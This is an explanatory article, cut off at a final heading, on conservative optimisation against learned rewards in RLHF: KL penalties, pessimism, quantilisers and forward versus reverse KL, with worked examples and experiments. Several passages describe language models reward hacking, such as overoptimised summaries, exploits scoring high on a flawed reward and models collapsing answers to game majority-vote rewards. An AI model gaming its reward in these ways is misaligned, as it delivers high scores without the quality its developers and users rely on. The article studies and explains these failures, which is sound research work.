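# The costs of conservative optimisation against learned rewards: inherited flaws, lost novelty and the pressure to loosen the limits

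## What does it mean to optimise conservatively against a learned reward?

To optimise conservatively is to improve a system's score on some measure while limiting how far the system may depart from behaviour its developers already trust, or while assuming the worst about options they have little data on. This matters most when the measure is unreliable, as it normally is for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody knows how to write a program that scores a reply for helpfulness, so developers train a second model, called a learned reward or reward model, to imitate people's judgements of helpfulness. They then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The reward model misjudges some replies, and training hard enough against it tends to push the chatbot towards those replies.

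The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning here means that the model produces outputs, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of the same text and asked which was best. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach a style, such as positive sentiment. For summarising they used 60,000. Most later work asks people to choose between two replies, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the standard way to turn those choices into a score. It assumes that each reply y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends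 only on the gap:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of two replies with equal scores, and that they will prefer a reply with a 2-point lead about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that adding a constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter and a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

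Some of the resulting errors are easy to find. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a team at OpenAI trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the models tended to give longer summaries higher scores. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

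Errors on unfamiliar outputs are harder to find and can be much larger. Zhao gives the example of a medical question where a rater chooses a cautious answer over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice isn't enough to determine how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would judge two longer answers, so many scoring rules fit it. Thousands of comparisons narrow these down to rules that roughly agree on replies like the ones compared, but the rules may still disagree on kinds of reply no rater saw. On those replies the reward model extrapolates, and its score may be far too high or far too low. Scores that are too high do the most visible damage, because optimisation selects for high scores.

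### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call it overoptimisation when raising the learned reward past some point makes true quality worse. Measuring this with people is expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

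The simplest optimiser they tried was best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To gauge how far this moved the outputs, they used the KL divergence from the starting model: the average, over the new policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. (A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, so a language model is one. The unit of KL divergence is the nat.) Taking the best of 1,000 replies comes to about 6 nats. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

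R(d) = d·(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score climbs, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues settled on this curve using n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Human raters see the same rise and fall. When the OpenAI summarisation team optimised lightly against an early reward model, people liked the summaries better. Under heavy optimisation they liked them less, and eventually the learned reward was negatively correlated with their preferences. One overoptimised summary, of a 28-year-old man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Posts about a broken fridge and about a roommate who charged a guest rent produced near copies of the same rant. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary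 overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model does get better at earning the learned reward, even on new prompts, but that reward is the wrong target.

Optimising too hard against a learned reward can also make recent models less accurate. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a learned reward to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% when there were 512 answers to choose from. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute this to larger pools containing more atypical answers, some of which score well through accidents of the reward model's training.

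How far one can safely optimise against a learned reward seems to depend on how much comparison data the reward was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a stylised model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. Their experiments with a large gold model fit the rule closely. If the rule holds generally, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. They describe a KL limit fixed in advance as the consensus recipe against overoptimisation.

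### Staying near a reference

A budget or a penalty needs something to measure distance from. The reference policy is the fixed model that developers keep the trained model close to, usually the one that training started from. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the data the learner must learn from.

In the simplest of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the original language model both wrote all the continuations that people compared and served as the reference, so staying near the reference meant staying near the data. These roles separate once developers gather new comparisons of outputs from the model as it trains. Ziegler and colleagues also did this, and it turned out to matter for summarising. In healthcare, the behaviour policy might be doctors' past decisions, with no reference model.

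The usual training objective combines the reward with a proximity penalty:

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference, and β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid and encourages variety. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent, since the raters were not judging coherence.

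This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define a policy π* by

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and the π_ref terms cancel:

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π* itself. (Nobody computes π* by listing every possible reply; training approximates it by sampling.)

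Training multiplies the reference's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales. Suppose that a prompt has two possible replies, that the reference gives them 80% and 20%, and that the learned reward scores the less common reply one point higher. That reply rises to about 22% with β = 10, 40% with β = 1 and 65% with β = 0.5. If the two replies score the same, they stay at 80% and 20% whatever β is, because, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes, equally rewarded replies keep the odds the reference gave them. A reply to which the reference gives zero probability can never appear. Language models seldom assign an exact zero, but Zhao warns that the probability of a whole reply can be astronomically small, and a less probable reply needs a higher reward to become common.

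*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference is a prior belief about what a good reply looks like, the reward is evidence, and π* is the updated belief. On this reading, the penalty looks more like a reasonable way to treat evidence one only half trusts than a brake added for safety. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage a bad reward can do without improving the reward.

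### Pessimism

The other family of conservative methods adjusts the scores. The basic idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner must choose using a fixed set of past data and can't run new trials. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a simple case to show why picking the option with the highest average reward in the data can fail. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. Several others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so their true average is 1/4. The data contain hundreds of trials of the good option and perhaps a single trial of one of the bad ones. If that trial gave a reward of 1, the bad option's average in the data is 1, and the learner picks it.

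The remedy is to choose the option with the largest value of r̂(a) − b(a), where r̂(a) is the average payment observed for option a and b(a) is a penalty that shrinks as trials of that option accumulate. Rashidinejad and colleagues make the penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of those trials. With ten options and 1,000 trials in total, their formula subtracts about 0.07 from the good option, which was tried 900 times, and about 2.2 from the lucky one, which was tried once, leaving scores of about 0.43 and −1.2. The method compares options by cautious lower estimates of their value, so it rejects an untested option even when that option is excellent.

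Applying this to language models requires a measure of how unsure the reward model is about a given reply. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, observe that an ordinary reward model, which outputs a single number, provides no principled measure of this. They propose a model that outputs a distribution of possible rewards, and they score each reply by −β·log E[exp(−r/β)], an average that gives the most weight to low rewards. This score is close to the plain mean when β is very large and close to the worst case when β is very small.

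In a more practical approach, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies, then used its prediction error on a new reply to estimate how unfamiliar that reply was. With 512 candidate replies per problem, subtracting a multiple of that error from the reward raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%.

Rashidinejad and colleagues trace both families to one intuition, that a learner should avoid what its data covers poorly. The two families can still treat the same reply differently, because a proximity penalty depends on how improbable the reply is under the reference model, while pessimism depends on how uncertain its score is. A rare reply that the reward model can score reliably therefore gets a large penalty under the first method but a small one under the second.

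### Learned and verifiable rewards

Some tasks need no reward model. A program can run unit tests, or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and return a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly released family of language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training. Its recipe keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, says the method is appealing because flattery works on a learned scorer but not on a program that checks whether tests pass. It also notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

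Mechanical checks can also be wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a model can produce more and more wrong answers that the check accepts, so that the average reward rises while real performance falls. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) treats the check as exact in mathematics and code and as a proxy nearly everywhere else. This slightly overstates how reliable checks are for code, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

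Still, the case for conservatism is stronger with a learned reward than with a sound check. An unfamiliar answer that passes a sound check is probably good, so penalising unfamiliarity helps little, whereas a high score from a learned reward is weak evidence that an unfamiliar answer is good. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert judges verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation and reports that several recent recipes for tool-using agents have dropped the penalty altogether. We can therefore infer rather little about training a model to give good advice from an experiment in which dropping the penalty helps on mathematics.

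### Three complaints

Critics of conservative optimisation say that it preserves mistakes. If the reference favours a common misconception over the truth, and the reward model scores the two equally, then π* favours the misconception by the same ratio.

They also say that it excludes better answers that the reference rarely or never gives. Yu and colleagues make this criticism of methods that keep the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original, because these methods penalise unusual answers whether or not the reward model misjudges them.

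The remaining complaint is that if conservatism reduces performance, developers who compete on performance have an incentive to be less conservative. The team behind GLM-5, one of the models Lambert discusses, removed the penalty to speed up improvement.

Each complaint may hold for learned rewards but not for verifiable ones, or the reverse. The problems could also have causes other than the penalty, since a model trained with β at zero still begins from the same starting model and still learns only from outputs it produces.

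## What price does an unfamiliar but better answer pay?

Under a proximity penalty, the price of an unfamiliar answer depends on how improbable the answer is under the reference policy. Suppose that the reference gives some answer a probability p, and that training produces a model that always gives that answer. The log-ratio between the two models' probabilities is then log(1/p), so the penalty comes to

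β·log(1/p)

If an answer has a probability p of one in a million under the reference model, a policy that always gives it incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, which lowers the reward by 1.38 units when β is 0.1. The penalty rises slowly, since making the answer ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats. But it has no upper limit and is infinite at p = 0, so such an answer can never appear.

The price is the same if the new answer only has to draw level with a familiar rival. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that under the optimal policy π* two answers are equally probable when

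r(new) − r(old) = β·(log π_ref(old) − log π_ref(new))

If the reference almost always gives the old answer, log π_ref(old) is close to zero and the right-hand side is close to β·log(1/p). A new answer becomes more likely than the old one exactly when its reward advantage exceeds this amount. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two good answers, a more familiar one with a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one with a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the better-rewarded answer takes the lead once β drops below about 0.132. In the simulation, it was behind at β = 0.15 and ahead at β = 0.10.

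### A good answer and an exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference nearly always gives A, which has a true value and a learned reward of 0.5. B and C each have a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ and a learned reward of 1. B's true value is also 1, but C is an exploit with a true value of 0.

Moving from A to either of the others gains 0.5 in learned reward, so B and C overtake A once β falls below 0.5/13.8, or about 0.036. The formula for π* gives these results:

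| β | Price of B or C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 99.97% | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 95.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | under 0.001% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.5 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 doubles the average learned reward but leaves the average true value at 0.5, because every gain from B comes with an equal loss from C. The penalty is the same for B and C because it depends only on their reference probabilities, which are equal, and no choice of β will separate them.

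Better reward information will help if β is low enough. If further comparisons corrected C's score to 0.5, the model would give B almost every time at β = 0.02, and the average true value would be close to 1. At β = 0.1, the same correction would achieve almost nothing, because B's share would still be 0.015%. Strong conservatism therefore also limits the benefit of a good reward model.

The example assumes that B and C are equally common. If there were nine exploits for every good answer among the rare high scorers, the average true value at β = 0.02 would fall to about 0.1. So the right β depends on how often a high score on an unfamiliar answer is deserved, which developers usually don't know.

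GX-Chen and colleagues propose a way to remove the disadvantage of unfamiliar good answers. Their algorithm sets a threshold score above which an answer counts as good. It gives every good answer the reward of the most familiar one, plus β times the log of the most familiar answer's reference probability divided by its own. This exactly cancels the penalty's bias towards familiar answers, so all the good answers end up equally probable. In experiments with language models and with models that design molecules, the method improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would give A, B and C a probability of one third each. The exploit gets the same correction, so the method is safe only to the extent that scores above the threshold can be trusted.

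### The price of a long answer

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the KL divergence of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) sets out, and small departures add up. If the reference model gives each token in a 500-token answer half the probability that the trained model does, the total is 500·log 2, or about 347 nats.

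At β = 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 34.7 units of reward. A correct answer typically receives a verifiable reward of only 1, so the departure is worthwhile only when β is below about 0.003. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value, at which the penalty for the 500-token departure is 0.35. The size of this penalty is probably much of the reason β is so small in long reasoning tasks.

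Length alone adds nothing to the penalty, however. If an answer opens with a one-in-a-million idea and then continues just as the reference would have from there, the penalty is 13.8 nats whether the answer runs to 50 tokens or 5,000. Large penalties come from changes that run through the whole response, such as checking each step or merely using a new style of phrasing. A β small enough to permit those changes barely penalises short departures. At β = 0.001, for example, the penalty for exploit C is 0.014.

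*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses a shortcut of this kind in training without an answer key, where a model earns reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The model can earn that reward with little penalty by settling on the same final answer every time, because this changes only a few tokens. The paper proposes leaving the answer tokens out of both the reward's training signal and the penalty, so that the model can improve its score only by changing its reasoning. The penalty that discourages good new reasoning would then also discourage collapsing the reasoning to force agreement, since the collapse would produce a KL divergence at least proportional to the reasoning's length. The proof assumes that the collapse changes a constant fraction of the tokens.

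A very small β also does little to preserve variety. At β = 0.02, the familiar answer A almost disappears. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, if two answers are equally familiar and one has a reward just 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a general version in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* for groups of similar solutions, which they call strategies. For any probability below 1, the optimal policy puts at least that much on a single strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. In their training runs, accuracy eventually collapsed even with a KL penalty.

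### A cap on every action

A KL penalty applies to the average departure, whereas a quantiliser limits the departure for each action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q.

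*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines quantilization formally. A quantilizer takes actions in order of score, highest first, until their base probabilities add up to q, then chooses among them in proportion to those probabilities. Each action that fits entirely within this top fraction has probability D(a)/q, where D(a) is its base probability and dividing by q makes the total equal one. The last action may fit only in part, in which case it gets less than D(a)/q, and every lower-ranked action gets zero. So no action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

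A limit on harm follows in one line. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, and let Q(a) be the quantiliser's probability for action a. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = E_D[c]/q

A quantiliser that chooses from the top 10% therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that chooses from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. The proof doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds however wrong the score is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

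The bound requires that costs are never negative, or at least that hidden benefits are limited in size. Carey proves that if an action can be better or worse than its score by any amount, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee. This is because the base distribution may contain a large hidden benefit that offsets a large hidden harm, and a quantiliser might discard the benefit and keep the harm.

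In the example, with the reference as the base distribution and q = 0.1, B and C each rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and the quantiliser still gives A 99.998% of the time. For B to appear half the time, q must fall to two in a million. C then appears the other half, and the guarantee allows expected harm up to 500,000 times that of the base distribution. If C causes harm H, the expected harm rises from a millionth of H to half of H, which is exactly that limit. The quantiliser is no better than the penalty at separating B from C, and people disagree about whether one with a cautious q would be useful enough to build.

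The quantiliser does differ from the KL penalty in how it handles a badly inflated score. If the reward model gives C a score of 2 instead of 1, C's share under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 jumps from 0.015% to about 77%, because the odds grow exponentially with the reward. Under the quantiliser with q = 0.1, C moves ahead of B in the ranking, but its probability stays at 10⁻⁵.

Limiting KL divergence also gives a much weaker guarantee than capping how much each action's probability can rise. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 is never more than log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, but another policy within 2.3 nats could give C about 20% of the time, 20,000 times as often as the quantiliser does. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one very unlikely action far more likely. A developer who fears a single catastrophic output more than a general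 decline in quality should prefer the cap.

That cap has to apply to whole answers. If a system chose each of 500 tokens from the top half of the reference's distribution, every token could become twice as likely, and the whole answer 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely. The logarithm of that number is the same 347 nats as before.

### Charging for what the model drops

The usual penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), known as the reverse KL divergence. It averages over the trained model's own outputs, so it heavily penalises outputs the reference model would be unlikely to produce. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's outputs instead, so it mainly penalises the trained model for making those outputs less likely. New behaviour increases this penalty only by leaving less probability for them.

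Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, work out the price exactly. If a policy moves a share q of its probability to outputs that the reference never gives, and keeps the rest in the reference's proportions, its forward KL divergence is

−log(1 − q)

This q is a share of probability and is unrelated to the quantiliser's q. The penalty for moving half the probability outside the support is 0.69 nats, and for moving 90% it is 2.3 nats. Under reverse KL, the penalty for any such move is infinite.

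With β = 0.1, the best policy under forward KL gives A a probability of only 20% and B and C 40% each, whereas under reverse KL B and C had 0.015% each. This result hardly depends on how rare B and C are. Even if the reference gave them a probability of exactly zero, the best policy would move 80% of its probability to the two of them, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that every way of dividing that 80% would then score equally well under the objective. All of it could go to B, for an average true value of 0.9, or to C, for an average of 0.1. Forward KL therefore lets in exploits as readily as the better answers that reverse KL keeps out.

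Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have seen this as a reason to avoid forward KL. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) found that policies trained with forward KL often chose actions absent from the data. This was partly because the policies were too simple to fit two separate clusters of actions, so they spread over the gap between them. Reverse KL kept the policy to one cluster in the data. GX-Chen and colleagues caution that such intuitions carry over poorly to language models, which are flexible enough to fit both clusters. They find that, with either direction of KL, the variety of the optimal policy depends mostly on β and on how rewards compare with reference probabilities.

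### The RAPO experiments

In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (October 2025), Deng, Wei and colleagues tested whether the direction of the KL penalty limits reasoning models. Critics had observed that models trained with verifiable rewards solve more problems than their starting models when given one attempt, but often no more, or fewer, when given hundreds. Deng and colleagues blame reverse KL, because its optimal policy can only reweight outputs the reference model already produces. They prove that adding a bonus for randomness doesn't help, because it makes rare outputs more likely but leaves outputs with zero probability at zero.

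Their method, RAPO, uses forward KL together with such a bonus. It also flattens the reference distribution where rewards are low, to encourage exploration. A variant, RAPO-light, leaves out the flattening. They compared both with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same question. GRPO used its standard reverse KL penalty. All three started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters and trained on about 8,000 of the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, and the penalty's weight was 0.001.

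The tests were the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Deng and colleagues drew 2,048 answers to each question and estimated pass@1024, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. They called a question hard if the starting model had failed it in all 2,048. The 7-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

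| | AIME 2024, all | AIME 2025, all | AIME 2024, hard | AIME 2025, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.7% | 64.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 74.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| RAPO-light | 68.8% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| RAPO | 80.9% | 71.4% | 35.0% | 47.9% |

RAPO beat both the starting model and GRPO on all four measures, but the tests were small, with 30 questions from 2024 and 29 from 2025. RAPO's lead over GRPO was about two questions on each full test. Judging by the starting model's scores, at most six questions from 2024 and ten from 2025 were hard, so RAPO's lead on the hard questions was less than one question in 2024 and about three in 2025. With the smaller model, RAPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the full 2024 test and slightly better on the full 2025 test.

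RAPO-light tests forward KL more directly because it changes fewer other things. It answered about four more questions than GRPO on the 2025 exam paper but nearly two fewer on the 2024 one, where it also scored well below the starting model. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate forward KL because standard GRPO, unlike RAPO-light, has no bonus for randomness.

Reverse KL also seems unlikely to have excluded correct answers in the way the theory describes. With a weight of 0.001, the reward for a correct answer exceeds the penalty as long as the KL term is below 1,000 nats, so the answer's reference probability can be as low as one in 10⁴³⁴. GRPO with reverse KL also solved some of the hard questions. Failing 2,048 times shows that a correct answer is rare, but its probability may not be zero, and a second batch of attempts from the starting model might well have solved a few of these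 questions. If forward KL does help, the reason may be that it changes the course of training, perhaps by discouraging the model from dropping alternatives early.

The baseline probably has a further problem. Computing the exact KL divergence over all possible answers is infeasible, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues show that the estimate GRPO normally uses has the right value on average but the wrong gradient, and the gradient is what changes the model. This gradient weights each sampled token by the reference's probability divided by the model's, which turns an average over the model's choices into an average over the reference's, so its effect resembles that of forward KL. According to *What Broke & Why*, nearly every GRPO implementation has this flaw. Deng and colleagues describe their baseline as standard GRPO, so it probably has the flaw too. If it does,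 they were comparing two penalties that both behave somewhat like forward KL. RAPO's penalty is a sampled estimate used in the same way, so its gradient probably isn't exactly that of forward KL either.

For the same reason, a published β can be a poor guide to how strongly a model was actually penalised. In another arrangement that Shah and colleagues examined, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so even β = 1 adds only noise. When they trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, the arrangement with the correct reverse KL gradient did better than the flawed ones on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. *What Broke & Why* recommends this arrangement for now, and adds that the same GRPO recipe gives different results in different software libraries because they combine per-token losses differently.

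Other direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL disagree. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with a small Qwen model, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's outputs too random. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but its reference was a modified copy of the current model, not a fixed starting model, so the penalty served a different purpose. On this evidence, changing the direction of the penalty may help in some set-ups, but nobody has shown that reverse KL is what confines reasoning models to their starting abilities.

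### Rewards that the data cannot reveal

Forward KL lets a policy move outside the reference's support without a prohibitive penalty, but the learner still has to know which answers there are good. Zhao and colleagues prove that past data alone can't generally settle this. Their proof uses two actions. The reference always takes the first, which has a reward of 0, so the data contain only trials of that action. The second action has a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. With forward KL and β = 0.1, the best policy takes the second action 90% of the time in the first world and never in the second. The data are the same in both worlds, so no algorithm can use them to determine which policy is best.

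The problem goes away if β is at least as large as the range of possible rewards, because leaving the support is then never worthwhile. It also goes away if the learner considers only actions that the reference sometimes takes, which reverse KL enforces automatically. Carey reports a matching result for quantilisers, that a strategy giving any probability to an action outside the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly.

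The remaining option is to assume that rewards for familiar actions carry information about unfamiliar ones. Using any learned reward to score unfamiliar answers requires such an assumption. It can hold for B and fail for C, and the existing comparisons may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

RAPO did not have this problem. Its models produced new answers during training, and a program checked each one against the known solution, so an exploit like C would normally have received no reward. With a learned reward, the same fallible model would score any additional answers. People would have to judge some of the new answers before making B easier to reach was worth the risk of C.

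## Does staying close to a reference model preserve its mistakes?

Staying close to a reference preserves a mistake when the reward for correcting it is too small. Let c = log(π_ref(bad)/π_ref(good)), which measures how strongly the reference prefers a bad answer to a good one. By the same rule that decides when an unfamiliar answer overtakes a familiar one, π* reverses that preference only if

r(good) − r(bad) > β·c

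The condition also applies to groups of answers if all the answers in a group score the same. If the reference model states a misconception 99 times for every time it states the truth, c is log 99, or about 4.6, however many ways each can be worded. At β = 0.1, the truth becomes the more common answer once it scores 0.46 higher than the misconception.

When the reward comes from human comparisons, an accurate reward model scores the good answer log(p/(1 − p)) higher, where p is the share of people who prefer it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, put this into the formula for π*. The result is that π* reverses the reference's preference when people's odds in favour of the good answer, raised to the power 1/β, exceed the reference's odds against it. That gives these limits on the errors a reward can correct:

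| Share of people who prefer the good answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 361 to 1 | 6 trillion to 1 |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that preference training typically uses values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, the penalty should rarely preserve a mistake that most people recognise.

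The reward has to score the mistake lower than the correct answer, because equal scores leave their odds the same as in the reference. If the raters share the misconception, lowering β makes the model state it more often. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that would remove the reference's errors entirely. The reward for each output y is β·log(p(y)/π_ref(y)), where p is the distribution the developer wants. The reference then cancels out of the formula for π*, which leaves π* equal to p. Few real rewards contain that much information about where the reference goes wrong.

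### What training corrects in practice

Chen and colleagues tested how often training actually reverses the reference's preferences. They mainly studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the relation r = β·log(π/π_ref) + constant, which holds for the optimal policy, and substitutes it into the formula for people's choices. For a pair of replies, let Δ be the log of the trained model's probability for the preferred reply divided by its probability for the rejected one. The quantity that DPO minimises, its loss, is

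−log σ(β·(Δ + c))

Training starts with Δ = −c and a loss of 0.69, where Δ is the model's log-probability for the preferred reply minus that for the rejected one, and c is the size of the reference model's ranking error. The ranking flips when Δ reaches zero, where the loss is −log σ(β·c). With β = 0.1, that is 0.13 for an error of 20 nats and 0.007 for an error of 50 nats, so the model must reach a very low loss on a badly ranked pair before it ranks the pair correctly. Errors this large are common between long replies, because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

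The experiments used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, all old models now, and a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, the loss on held-out comparisons reached its lowest point when DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. After that, the model began to overfit. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

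The penalised objective does not seem to be the main problem. On another dataset, four open chat models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly, whereas perfectly optimising that objective would have given a median of 93–99% over a range of β values.

Ranking is also a rough measure of a model's mistakes. People often prefer the longer reply, and longer replies have lower total probability, so a model can rank a pair wrongly just because the better reply is longer. Adjusting for length raised the four models' ranking accuracy to 53–54%. Better rankings also didn't always mean better replies. As Pythia moved away from its reference, its ranking accuracy kept rising even after an automatic judge had begun to rate its replies lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that fitting the comparisons too closely damages the writing ability the model acquired before preference training.

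Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried to keep the benefits of the reference without its errors. They point out that DPO gives a pair less weight once the model does better on it than the reference, even if the model still prefers the wrong reply. For example, with β = 1, if the reference favours the wrong reply by 3 nats and the model still favours it by 1, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12, whereas a method that ignores the reference gives it 0.73. At β = 0.1, the margins would have to be ten times as large for the same effect.

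The HyPO method treats the reference as neutral wherever it disagrees with the recorded preference, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. On two automatic tests of instruction-following, it improved on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms. This is good evidence that the reference's errors hold DPO back. But ignoring the reference when it conflicts with a label also removes some protection against wrong labels.

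Choosing a better reference is another option, though it has limits. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference already trained on preferences favoured the rejected reply in about 45% of pairs, some of them probably because of length. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, which learns to imitate it, before training the smaller model on preferences. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that this order makes references worse because distillation tends to drop rare behaviours, including good ones. Preference training worked better when it came before distillation, both in a toy problem with eight clusters of outputs and with the SmolLM2 family of small language models. However, the distilled model was both the reference and the starting point, so it would seldom have produced the missing behaviours even without a penalty.

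### Majority preferences

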